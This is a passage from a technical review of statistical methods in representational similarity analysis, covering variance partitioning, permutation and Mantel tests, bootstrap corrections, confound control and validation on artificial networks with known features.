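In the milder example, the joint regression gives the low-level model a weight of −0.31. This would mean that two stimuli produce more similar activity the more they differ in the low-level property, which makes little sense as a description of a representation. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) states that the weaker model's weight turns negative when the correlation between the models exceeds the ratio of their fits, which here is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2. The variance inflation factor cannot reveal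 this sign reversal because it does not depend on how well either model fits the activity.

Some researchers therefore use non-negative regression, which keeps weights at or above zero. In the example, it would set the low-level weight to zero, leaving that model with no unique part and a shared part of 1 per cent. When two models correlate positively with each other and with the activity, this constraint always prevents a negative shared part. As the correlation between the models rises, the weight turns negative before the shared part does (at 0.2 and 0.38 respectively in the example).

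When two models correlate negatively, as they can in a crossed design, the shared part can be negative even if both models are correct and have positive weights. In the earlier example of four sentences about a dog and a cat, the wording and meaning matrices correlated at −0.5. If a system's distances are the sum of the two, each model explains 25 per cent of the variance alone, and together they explain 100 per cent. Each model's unique part is therefore 75 per cent, and the shared part is −50 per cent.

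Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations aligned with human visual cortex*, trained a network to predict what a person would see next as the eyes move across a photograph. Its matrix fitted the ventral visual cortex better than those of all the other networks they tested. They used non-negative regression to test whether any of these other networks explained variance that theirs did not. Of these other networks, the image classifier EfficientNet-B3 had the largest unique part, at 1.9 per cent of the variance. Their own network accounted for 90 per cent of what EfficientNet-B3 explained.

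Thorat and colleagues warn that suppression can inflate the joint model's fit, so the rivals' unique parts may be too large. The non-negative weights should already have prevented this for matrices that correlate positively. Inflation would not threaten their conclusion that the rivals add little, because the true unique parts would be even smaller. It would be a serious problem for a study that presented a unique part of 1.9 per cent as a discovery.

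### Partitioning on held-out data

When a researcher fits and evaluates a regression on the same data, adding a model never lowers R², even if the model is pure noise. Researchers therefore often measure the fit on held-out data, as Jozwik and colleagues did with their 229 labels. For example, *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) predicts brain activity from the language model LLaMA2-7B, from a set of interpretable semantic features, and from both together. It then puts the squares of the three held-out correlations into the two-model equations.

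Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so a prediction that correlates at −0.3 with the data would seem to explain 9 per cent of the variance. Lescroart and colleagues avoided this by restoring the minus sign after squaring.

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one on held-out data, which makes the unique part negative. Tarhan found this in a study of brain responses to videos of everyday actions. One model described which body parts the action involved, and the other described which body parts were visible. Both had many features, and they overlapped so much that the average variance inflation factor was 129. The joint regression fitted noise in the training data and predicted new data worse than the visible-body-parts model did alone. The negative values disappeared when Tarhan calculated R² on the training data, and also when she used regularised regression, which includes ridge.

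Lescroart and colleagues, however, avoided regularisation because it makes a partition harder to interpret, and their models had few enough features to manage without it. Tarhan suggests that a regularisation penalty may shrink the same feature's weight more in the joint regression than in a regression on one model, so the difference between the two fits would reflect the penalty as well as the features.

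*Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* (2023) reduces this problem by choosing the penalties once, in the joint model, and reusing them in every smaller model. It uses banded ridge regression, which gives each of the three sets of speech-sound features its own penalty. It then corrects the R² values for estimation biases that could otherwise produce nonsensical values for the unique or shared parts.

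A researcher can also check the subtraction by calculating the unique parts another way. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* takes each model's unique part from its regression on residuals, then subtracts both from the total explained variance to get the shared part. All the values must be percentages of the same total variance. In the running example, the semantic model explains 12.6 per cent of the variance that the low-level model leaves over, and the low-level model explains 2.1 per cent of what the semantic model leaves over. Subtracting these from 26.6 would give a shared part of 11.9 per cent instead of 14.4.

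Noise in the recordings lowers every part, so some studies divide by the noise ceiling. *Local learning is all you need* does this for the variance that one half of a network adds to the other. If a unique part is 3 per cent and the ceiling is a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling is squared and the corrected value is 0.03/0.25, or 12 per cent. The correction makes brain areas with different amounts of noise easier to compare, but it can give impossible values when the ceiling is close to zero. Lescroart and colleagues give the example of a voxel with a ceiling of 0.0001, where a correlation of 0.07 becomes a corrected correlation of 7. They discarded all voxels with a ceiling below 0.04.

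### The case against Venn diagrams

Papers usually draw the result as a Venn diagram, with a circle for each model and the shared variance where the circles overlap. Xiang and colleagues argue that this picture is misleading whenever predictors correlate. It treats variance as a fixed quantity divided among the models, but the variance a predictor explains depends on which others are in the regression. The diagram also can't show a negative shared variance, such as −0.5, or a model that lowers the fit on held-out data. They prefer to draw the data as an arrow and the models' best predictions as its projections onto a plane, which can show suppression without negative areas.

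The same objection applies to methods that judge each model by adding or removing it. In one simulation, Xiang and colleagues generated brain data for 20 subjects from a single component, A, and then tested several candidates. Adding candidates one at a time detected components that were absent from the data. In another simulation, the data contained only D, an interaction between A and B that overlapped with the other components. Removing D from the full model, which is how researchers calculate unique variance, often failed to detect it. Xiang and colleagues recommend fitting every combination of components, then either choosing the best one for the whole group or averaging over them with Bayesian weights.

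These arguments count against the diagram and the shared part more than against the unique part. The unique part is the loss in fit when the researcher leaves a model out, and that loss is real whether or not the other parts add up sensibly. The simulations by Schultheiß and colleagues also support using partitioning to estimate unique variance, because it overestimated the true value only slightly.

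A unique part does not measure how much of a property the brain area represents. In the arrow example, a model with no relation to the data had a unique part of 50 per cent, and in the simulation with D, the only component present could seem unnecessary. A large unique part is convincing when the model also fits well alone and has a positive weight. A small unique part shows only that the other models can predict nearly the same distances.

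The order of the unique parts by size is more reliable than their exact sizes. Tarhan found that the sizes changed with the choice of R² and regularisation, while the model with the largest unique part usually stayed the same. This is one researcher's experience, and it may not hold for models that correlate at 0.9, because their unique parts can be so small that their order depends on noise.

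## Testing whether a unique contribution is real

A unique contribution of 2 or 3 per cent could be real, or it could be an accident of the stimuli, the participants or the analysis. The standard significance test for a correlation is not a reliable way to tell which, because it assumes independent observations, and the distances in a matrix depend on one another.

Thirty stimuli give 435 pairwise distances, but these are not independent. Each pair shares a stimulus with 56 other pairs, so an odd response to one picture changes 29 distances at once. If the 435 distances were independent, any correlation above about 0.09 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 30 independent observations, the threshold would be 0.36.

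Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, calculate how strongly distances that share a stimulus are correlated. Suppose all stimuli produce the same activity apart from independent noise. The difference between the dog and cat patterns then correlates at 0.5 with the difference between the dog and car patterns, because both contain the noise in the dog pattern. The squared distances correlate at 0.5², or 0.25. Distances with no stimulus in common, such as dog–cat and car–bicycle, are uncorrelated.

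### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test deals with this by shuffling the stimuli instead of the distances. The researcher reorders the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way, then recalculates its correlation with the other matrix. Each stimulus keeps its whole set of distances, so the shuffled matrices have the same internal dependence as the original. The p-value is the share of orders, including the true one, that give a correlation at least as high as the true order does.

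The four pictures from the first section have 24 possible orders. Eight of these leave the category matrix unchanged, because the dog can swap with the cat, the car with the bicycle, and the animals with the vehicles. The category model's p-value is therefore 8/24, or 0.33, despite its correlation of 0.93. If the researcher shuffled the six distances separately, only one arrangement in 15 would fit as well, and the p-value would be 0.07. This lower p-value is misleading because most of those arrangements could not result from relabelling four pictures.

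With 30 stimuli there are too many orders to try, so researchers use a random sample. Bavaresco and colleagues shuffled the stimulus labels 1,000 times, and *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) also moves rows and columns together. The same logic applies when the rows are people, so *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) shuffles participants because its 28 pairs are not independent. But *A Comparison of Functional Networks Derived From Representational Similarity, Functional Connectivity* tests partial correlations between networks of brain regions by shuffling 120 pairs of regions individually, which can make p-values too small.

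Permutation can also correct similarity scores that are high for uninteresting reasons, such as the width and depth of the artificial networks being compared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares each score with scores from shuffled data. It sets scores that do not exceed the chance threshold to 0 and leaves perfect similarity at 1.

*Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* shows that including a matrix's diagonal can produce convincing correlations between unrelated datasets. Suppose two unrelated matrices for 30 stimuli have distances that average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their 435 distances are uncorrelated, but adding the 30 zeros on the diagonal raises the expected correlation to 0.62. A test of whether the correlation exceeds zero would miss this error, but shuffling the labels would reveal it, because the zeros stay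 on the diagonal and the shuffled correlations are just as high.

Testing unique variance against zero is also a mistake when it is calculated on the data used for fitting. It cannot be negative there, so even a useless model gets a small positive value in nearly every participant, and a test across participants would come out significant. The researcher should compare the unique variance with values from shuffled data or calculate it on held-out data.

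### New participants and new stimuli

A permutation test checks whether two matrices are related at all. To claim that one model fits better than another, a researcher also needs to know how much the result would vary if the experiment were repeated. The bootstrap estimates this by resampling the stimuli or participants with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeating the analysis on each new sample. When a stimulus appears more than once, Schütt and colleagues leave out the cells that compare it with itself.

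Many studies resample or test only across participants. This supports conclusions about new people seeing the same stimuli, but not about new stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli and ran experiments on small samples of those stimuli. When tests treated only participants as random, the false-positive rate rose with the number of participants, reaching 60 per cent with 40 participants. One model happened to do better on the chosen stimuli, and because everyone saw the same stimuli, adding participants made this chance difference more likely to be significant.

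A t-test across participants was valid in their simulations for the simpler question of whether one model fits better than chance. Tests of a unique contribution are more exposed to the problem because they compare a full model with one that is missing a predictor.

Resampling both stimuli and participants is the obvious solution, but in its simple form it counts measurement noise three times. If participants contribute a variance of 1, stimuli 4 and noise 2, the true variance is 7 and the simple two-way bootstrap gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. Resampling only participants gives 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling only stimuli gives 4 + 2 = 6. The surplus noise cancels in

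corrected variance = 2 × (participants only + stimuli only) − both,

which is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. The estimates were accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 stimuli. With fewer stimuli, the bootstrap overestimated the uncertainty, so a study like Proklova and colleagues', with 16 objects, would probably miss real differences more often.

Schütt and colleagues also simulated brain data from one layer of the image classifier AlexNet and tested whether they could identify that layer. A wrong layer performed significantly better than the true one in only 0.3 per cent of simulations, though the rate would be higher for models that are harder to tell apart. The bootstrap does not protect against a confound in the stimuli, because every resample contains it.

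### Giving the distances the right weight

Dependence between distances also makes it harder to pick the right model. Noise in one stimulus shifts all its distances together, so errors are much larger for some patterns of distances than for others. With 40 stimuli, noise that raises or lowers all distances at once has 40 times the variance of noise in most other patterns. An ordinary correlation removes this overall shift, but it still gives too much weight to the shifts caused by single stimuli.

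Whitening rescales the distances so that their errors are uncorrelated and equally large. Diedrichsen and colleagues build it into the cosine between the data distances d and the model distances m:

r<sub>w</sub> = dᵀV⁻¹m / √[(dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)].

The matrix V describes how the errors in the distances vary together. In the simplest case it has 1 on the diagonal, 0.25 for two pairs that share a stimulus and 0 for the rest. In simulations, tests that ignored this dependence chose the correct model 3 to 12 per cent less often than the best available test. The regression behind a variance partition can also use V, in which case it minimises (d − m)ᵀV⁻¹(d − m) instead of the ordinary sum of squares.

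With ordinary distances and independent noise, the whitened cosine is identical to linear centred kernel alignment, so network researchers who use that measure are already whitening. Whitened cosine values tend to be high, often close to 1, because any model that predicts positive distances gets some credit. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing each model with one in which all stimuli are equally far apart.

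Noise also makes measured distances too large, because two identical patterns look different once each has its own noise. If this bias is the same for every pair, it doesn't affect a correlation. But when neighbouring events share noise, as in the scans that Cai and colleagues analysed, their patterns look too similar. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of only 0.15 between neighbours. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The first model fitted better in about 77 per cent of simulations, although neither was correct.

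Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher multiplies the difference between two patterns in one scanning run by the difference between the same patterns in another run. The noise in the two runs is independent, so its contribution averages to zero. With these distances, the two models won equally often. However, cross-validation also increases variance. With only two runs, the variance of the distance between two identical patterns doubles.

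### The partial Mantel test

The permutation test for two matrices is called the Mantel test, after a 1967 paper on whether cancer cases cluster in space and time. The partial Mantel test works the same way but uses the partial correlation, so it seems the natural way to test whether a semantic model adds anything to a low-level one. *Individuals who see the good in the bad*, for example, uses it to check whether a match between people's emotional responses and their brain connectivity is specific to one brain network and one phase of the experiment.

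Biologists have used the test much more, often to ask whether genetic differences between sites follow environmental differences after controlling for the distance between the sites. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, showed that it can fail badly at this. They simulated two variables over a square area, each autocorrelated, meaning that nearby sites had similar values. The two variables were independent of each other, so a 5 per cent test should have found a relation in about 5 per cent of simulations. The false-positive rates under the strongest autocorrelation they tried were:

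| Simulation | False positives |
|---|---|
| 50 sites | 25–40% |
| 200 sites | Up to 55% |
| 196 real sites in Cameroon | 27.5% |

The Cameroon case used each site's measured elevation and an invented variable with the same autocorrelation as infection by a parasitic worm. Controlling for geographic distance barely helped, and four versions of the permutation procedure gave the same results.

The test fails because shuffling removes one variable's smoothness as well as its relation to the other variable. Two independent but smooth variables often correlate by chance. These chance correlations are weaker after shuffling, so the observed correlation looks exceptional by comparison. Regressing out distance does not solve the problem, because a smooth variable has bumps and hollows that a straight-line relation with distance cannot describe. The partial test did work when the only spatial structure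 was a linear trend.

### When clustered stimuli carry the same risk

Photographs often come in clusters. Suppose a researcher uses 40 pictures, five each of eight kinds of thing, such as dogs, cars and chairs. The system registers whether a thing has legs, and the model describes whether people usually find it outdoors. Each property is true of every picture in four of the kinds and no picture in the other four. The two properties are unrelated in the world at large.

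Eight kinds can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the kinds are assigned to groups at random, the two splits will be identical in 1 case out of 35, and in another 16 they will differ only by a swap of one kind from each group. In those 16 cases, the two matrices correlate at 0.23, and shuffling the 40 pictures gives a p-value of about 0.004. The researcher would therefore find a significant relation in 17 of the 35 cases, or 49 per cent of the time.

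Adding a control matrix that marks which pictures are of the same kind does not help, because the partial Mantel test still gives a p-value below 0.03 in the 16 cases, even though the correlation falls from 0.23 to 0.125. Shuffling whole kinds raises that p-value to 17/35, or 0.49, and leaves only the identical splits significant, which are 3 per cent of cases. A bootstrap over stimuli should also resample whole kinds, because resampling individual pictures treats them as 40 independent examples.

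The two matrices really are correlated over these 40 pictures, so the risk arises only if the researcher claims that the relation holds for other kinds of thing. Even then, it arises only if both the activity and the model vary mainly between kinds. Forty pictures of 40 unrelated things would not have the problem, and neither would a model such as brightness if it varied freely within every kind. When the model is just the label of the kind, the test correctly detects that activity differs between kinds, but not which of their many differences is responsible.

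Stories and films resemble the map more closely. Topic, sentence length and visual motion all change gradually, so neighbouring moments are alike in several unrelated ways. Guillot and Rousset mention shifting one variable along, instead of shuffling it, as a fix for regularly spaced data. Shifting a story's features by a few minutes relative to the brain recordings breaks the match between them but keeps both smooth.

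Before Guillot and Rousset's paper, Legendre and Fortin had concluded from simulations that the Mantel tests were valid. Guillot and Rousset attribute this conclusion to simulated data with little or no autocorrelation at the relevant scale. Legendre, Fortin and Borcard (2015), in *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?*, later judged it incorrect to use the test to control for spatial correlation, because its null hypothesis is about distances, whereas that of correlation analysis is about the values used to calculate them.

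Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure*, replaced free shuffling with a randomisation that preserves spatial structure, which corrected the false-positive rate in every scenario they tried. They found that the bias shrank with more samples, but Guillot and Rousset found that error rates rose between 50 and 200 sites, so a large sample is not a reliable safeguard.

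Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, defend the Mantel test for some uses. They found no excess of false positives when only one of two correlated variables was autocorrelated, and a stricter significance threshold reduced the excess when more than one was. They also advise against turning values measured on single items into distances. RSA does this with brightness and word length, so an encoding model may be a better test for such properties. That model would still need a shuffle that preserves the cluster and time structure of the data.

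### Controlling for a badly measured confound

All these tests assume that the control matrix measures the confound perfectly. If it doesn't, part of the confound's effect remains after the control, and a correct significance test will detect it.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools. In 120 simulated days, ice cream sales and drownings correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a significant correlation of 0.33. Controlling for the ratings left a false effect in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations.

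The same thing can happen with meaning and appearance. Suppose a brain area's geometry depends only on low-level structure, with which it correlates at 0.6. Semantic distances correlate with that structure at 0.7, so they correlate with the activity at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The researcher's low-level matrix has a reliability of 0.6, which means that it correlates with the true low-level structure at √0.6, or 0.77. It therefore correlates with the activity at 0.46 and with the semantic model at 0.54. The partial correlation is

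(0.42 − 0.46 × 0.54) / √[(1 − 0.46²)(1 − 0.54²)] = 0.23.

A partition of the same data gives the semantic model 4 per cent of unique variance, although the area registers nothing about meaning. The false effect depends on the reliability of the low-level matrix:

| Reliability of the low-level matrix | False partial correlation | False unique variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.3% |
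| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 7.9% |

More data makes this mistake more likely, because the expected partial correlation stays at 0.23 while the threshold for significance falls. A partial correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant with 30 independent observations, but only 0.11 with 300. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 76 per cent for 30,000 observations with a reliability of 0.4, even though the underlying correlations were only 0.2. With 30 observations and correlations of 0.6, the rate was 12 per cent.

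Noise in the brain recordings does not cause this error. It shrinks the brain activity's correlations with both models by the same factor, so a partial correlation that should be zero stays at zero. Readers therefore can't tell from a study's noise ceiling whether its control is sound.

Control matrices built from ratings or reaction times become more reliable with more measurements. Quadrupling the number of raters would raise a reliability of 0.6 to about 0.86, which would cut the false partial correlation from 0.23 to 0.09. Pixel distances have no measurement noise, but they may be an imperfect stand-in for the visual property the brain uses, as silhouettes were for perceived shape in Bracci and Op de Beeck's pictures. A perfectly repeatable matrix that correlates at 0.77 with the relevant property can leave the same false effect as a noisy matrix with a reliability of 0.6, and repeating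 the measurement would not reveal the problem.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the confound as an unobserved variable and estimate its effect from imperfect measurements. If the reliability is known, a researcher can instead divide the low-level matrix's correlations by the square root of its reliability. Dividing 0.46 and 0.54 by 0.77 recovers the true correlations of 0.6 and 0.7, and the false effect disappears. If the researcher wrongly assumes a reliability of 0.8, a partial correlation of 0.15 remains.

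When the reliability of the low-level matrix is unknown, the researcher can calculate how low it would have to be to explain the result. In the running example, the confound alone predicted a semantic correlation of 0.24, but the actual correlation was 0.50. The semantic effect disappears when 0.24 divided by the reliability equals 0.50, which is at a reliability of 0.48. If the matrix is clearly more reliable than that, imperfect measurement alone cannot explain the semantic contribution. Researchers could easily report this threshold next to a partial correlation.

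### Results that change with the analysis

A significant result may also depend on how the researcher processed the data. Sen Sarma, Boruah and Srivastava (2025), in *How Robust Are fMRI- and EEG-Based Representational Similarity Analysis?*, reran analyses under many reasonable combinations of choices, such as how to normalise the signal and how to define a brain area. For one person's fMRI scans, 126 of 335 alternative pipelines produced a matrix significantly similar to the original pipeline's. For EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, all 250 alternative pipelines did.

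These figures probably overstate the difference between the two methods. The EEG pipelines differed in the electrodes, the time window and how a classifier was tested, but not in how the signal was cleaned beforehand. The fMRI test used only 19 shuffles. If the original order counts as one of the orders, 19 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, yet the threshold was 0.025. Some of the 209 failures may therefore be due to a coarse test of one person's data.

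The comparison of models is more worrying because its result depended on the pipeline. An earlier study had found that networks trained on both images and text matched the hippocampus better than networks trained on only one. Sen Sarma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 pipelines on scans of five people, and in half of the pipelines the vision networks matched significantly better than the combined ones. In the parahippocampal area, the combined networks matched significantly better than the vision networks in 13 pipelines and significantly worse in at least 10, so a researcher who ran only one pipeline could have published either conclusion.

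Ramirez (2020) found in simulations that a single preprocessing step, subtracting the mean, can create deceptively complex structure. Suppose two stimuli produce the patterns (1, 2) and (3, 6), which point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. Subtracting the average pattern, (2, 4), does not change the straight-line distance between them, but it leaves (−1, −2) and (1, 2), which point in opposite directions and have the largest possible cosine distance, 2.

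The share of pipelines that agree on a result is not the probability that it is true, because some pipelines are better than others. If a step changes the ranking of the models, the researcher should find out why rather than take a majority vote. But a unique contribution of 2 per cent that appears under only one method of normalisation is weak evidence, whatever its p-value.

### One score for every trial

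*Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* proposes a different way to account for variation between stimuli. The method correlates each row of the brain matrix with the same row of the model matrix, instead of correlating the two whole matrices. This gives one score per trial. Researchers then analyse the scores with a mixed-effects model, a regression that can treat both participants and stimuli as random samples. For instance, they could test whether the brain matches a visual model more closely on trials that people later remember.

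For the four pictures and the shape model, the row scores (Spearman correlations) are 1 for the dog, 0.5 for the cat, 1 for the car and 0.5 for the bicycle. Their average is 0.75, close to the 0.74 for the whole matrix. The cat and the bicycle score lower only because the model makes their outlines too different from each other. The cell for that pair is in both rows, so this one error lowers both scores.

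Both *eLife* reviewers of the first version raised concerns about this dependence, because a standard mixed-effects model assumes that the rows are independent after accounting for participants and stimuli. One noted that false positives did not seem to increase in the simulations, but found no clear justification for the procedure. The same reviewer criticised a simulation for drawing every cell of the matrix independently, because real distances are never independent, and pointed out that ranking distances within rows tests something different from ranking them across the whole matrix.

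The reviewer's more serious objection is that a low score is ambiguous. The empirical study showed each stimulus once, so the researchers could not separate the response to a stimulus from noise on that trial. The method instead assumes that the model matrix is the brain's true geometry and treats every departure from it as noise. That may be acceptable for comparing remembered and forgotten trials under one agreed model. It is a poor basis for choosing between meaning and appearance, because a trial can score low on the semantic model either when the recording is noisy or when the brain area does not represent meaning. Showing each stimulus at least twice would help separate these cases, since a pattern that repeats reliably but does not fit the model is evidence against the model.

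## Trying the methods on networks whose features are known

A significance test can show that a model matrix improves the fit by more than chance, but not that the matrix represents the right property. Researchers have no known answer to check against for a brain area, but they can create one for an artificial network by training it to rely on a particular feature. If removing that feature ruins the network's accuracy, the training worked. The researchers then analyse the network's activity as though its features were unknown and check whether the analysis identifies the right one.

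In an early test of this kind, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compared networks trained on different features of images, including shape and texture. Similarity was highest between networks trained on the same feature, and the analysis was most sensitive to the trained feature even when another feature was fairly strongly correlated with it. However, two texture networks resembled each other much less than two shape networks did, although both networks in each pair were trained on the same task.

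### A network that reads one pixel

Dujmović and colleagues tested much stronger confounds. They began with two systems defined by formulas, which both take in points on a plane. In the first system, the similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them. In the second, it depends on the angle between them, measured from the origin. The researchers gave both systems two sets of 100 points, each divided into two clusters:

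| Centres of the two clusters | Straight-line distance | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

Both systems separate the clusters in the first set, so their similarity matrices correlate strongly. In the second set, the clusters lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the first system separates them and the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the false match a mimic effect, in which two systems that respond to different properties have similar geometries because the properties are confounded in the stimuli. They call the change between the two sets a modulation effect, because the correlation between the same two systems depends on which stimuli the researcher uses.

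They then produced both effects in image classifiers. They trained a copy of VGG-16 on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added one pixel to every image, at a position that depended on the category. A computer search found ten positions such that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the distances in the network. For example, if dogs and cats were close together in the network, the dog pixel and the cat pixel would be close together in the image. In two other versions of the dataset, the distances between pixel positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the network's distances.

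Networks trained on the altered images classified them perfectly, but performed near chance when the pixel was missing. They had learned to use the pixel instead of the objects. The normal network did equally well with and without the pixel.

When the pixel positions matched the normal network's geometry, the pixel network's similarity to the normal network approached the noise ceiling and was about as high as the similarity between two normally trained networks. The similarity was much lower when the positions were uncorrelated with that geometry, and lower still when they were negatively correlated with it. On images without the pixel, all three kinds of pixel network had low similarity to the normal network.

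These low scores rule out the possibility that the pixel networks also learned ordinary object features and relied on the pixel only in the final classification step. If they had, their geometry should have resembled the normal network's regardless of where the pixels were.

### Matching monkey and human cortex

The same procedure works with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. This region is a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. They added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels instead of a single pixel, because the networks struggled to learn from one pixel with so few images. The patch networks started from random weights, so they could not have kept object features from earlier training on photographs.

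With the patches in positively correlated positions, these networks matched monkey cortex about as well as a normally trained network. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the supplement to an earlier version of the study, reports a p-value of 0.384 for the difference. This does not prove that the two matched equally well, and the test used only the 28 distances between categories. But when the researchers compared all 3,200 images individually, the patch networks scored higher than the normally trained ones. Networks trained with patches in uncorrelated positions matched the cortex significantly less well.

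In both experiments, the researchers had used the target geometry to position the confound. No natural confound is positioned this way, so in their last study they placed the pixels by hand, without looking at the brain data. The images showed human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects, and the researchers arranged the pixels to follow this hierarchy of categories. In one arrangement, the pixels for inanimate things were near the top of the image and those for living things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right.

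They made five such arrangements and compared the resulting networks with scans of human inferior temporal cortex for 92 pictures. The pixel networks matched the cortex as well as normally trained networks did (p = 0.647 for the difference). Networks trained with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

This result is the most relevant to ordinary research, because colour, texture or any other property could have the same effect if it followed the category hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences about mechanism are "not just possible but also probable". The experiment is strong evidence that such mistakes are possible, but it does not show that they are probable. The researchers placed the pixels to follow the hierarchy, and they did not measure how closely natural colours or textures follow it.

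### What variance partitioning would report

These experiments used raw correlations, so it is worth working out whether variance partitioning would have caught the mistake. Suppose the distances in a pixel network exactly copy the distances between pixel positions. A matrix of object features, taken from a normal network, correlates with the pixel-position matrix at 0.9. A brightness matrix correlates with object features at 0.3 and with pixel positions at 0.27. The results with and without the pixel-position matrix are:

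| Part | Without pixel positions | With pixel positions |
|---|---|---|
| Object features only | 74% | 0% |
| Brightness only | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel positions only | – | 19% |
| Object features and brightness | 7% | 0% |
| Object features and pixel positions | – | 74% |
| All three | – | 7% |
| Unexplained | 19% | 0% |

A researcher who left out the pixel-position matrix would assign 74 per cent of the variance uniquely to object features that the network does not use. A permutation test would not reveal the error, because the object-feature matrix does correlate with the network's distances over these stimuli. More data of the same kind would make the result more significant.

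Adding the pixel-position matrix reduces the unique part for object features to the correct value of zero, but leaves only 19 per cent unique to the true explanation.

The 19 per cent of variance left unexplained in the first analysis could be a sign that the model is incomplete, since a complete model should explain all the variance in noise-free data. But if noise limited the true model's correlation with the distances to 0.5, object features would still reach 0.45. Many studies could not detect the difference between those two correlations.

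Moving the pixels would be more informative. If their positions were uncorrelated with the object features, the object-feature matrix would explain nothing, and even a researcher who had never thought of pixels would see that it had failed. A researcher can add a control matrix only after identifying the confound. Dujmović and colleagues make this point about confound regression, counterbalancing and commonality analysis, and know of no statistical method that completely eliminates unknown confounds in such high-dimensional images.

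### Equal use, unequal variance

Analysis of the pixel networks names a feature that they do not use, but an analysis can also overlook a feature that a network does use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two answers were statistically independent, and the network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists.

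The researchers examined the last layer before the output, where the network has already computed both answers and only needs to read them out. Their follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in this layer and the hard feature around 5 per cent.

The hard feature was important despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's hard answer for every list, without changing its easy answers, by shifting the activity along the direction that encoded the hard feature. This took a smaller shift than reversing the easy answers because the activity patterns for the two hard answers were closer together.

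Converting the activity to distances makes the imbalance larger. Suppose each feature is present in half the lists, the two features change the activity in perpendicular directions, and the total variance is 1. A difference in one feature then adds four times that feature's share of the variance to the squared distance between two lists, which is 2 for the easy feature and 0.2 for the hard one. Explained variance depends on the square of these numbers, so the easy feature explains 100 times as much variance in the squared distances as the hard one. If the easy feature's model matrix had a unique part of 60 per cent, the hard feature's would have a unique part of 0.6 per cent, which most studies would miss.

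#### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The order of learning is part of the reason. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explained kept growing while the network learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The other reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. A simpler example is whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute "at least one is 1" and "both are 1" and combine them, or it can compute "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1" and combine those. Both methods give the same answer, but the intermediate activity is different. Some of the activity involved in computing a hard feature may therefore vary with its intermediate results rather than with the answer, and a model matrix based only on the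 answer would miss that activity.

To test this explanation, Lampinen and colleagues gave every combination of the four relevant inputs its own label and measured how much variance all the labels explained together. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features at the same time, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard inputs sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy one. The two causes together therefore account for most of the imbalance.

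Other properties of the training can affect a feature's share. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that came earlier in the network's output usually explained more variance near the output.

The easier feature does not always explain more of the variance. In one task, shape explained more variance than colour in residual networks, a common kind of image classifier, although the networks learned colour first. Training with a widely used method called Adam, combined with dropout (switching off random units during training), produced a slight bias toward the hard feature by the end of training. A researcher therefore cannot correct for difficulty by multiplying every hard feature's share of the variance by a fixed number.

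#### From unique variance to importance

In these experiments, a large unique part was a good sign that the network used a feature, since the easy feature did control one of the network's outputs. But the size of the unique part was a poor guide to the feature's importance. If a low-level model uniquely explained 20 per cent of the variance in a brain area and a semantic model uniquely explained 2 per cent, the low-level property would not necessarily matter ten times as much to what the area does.

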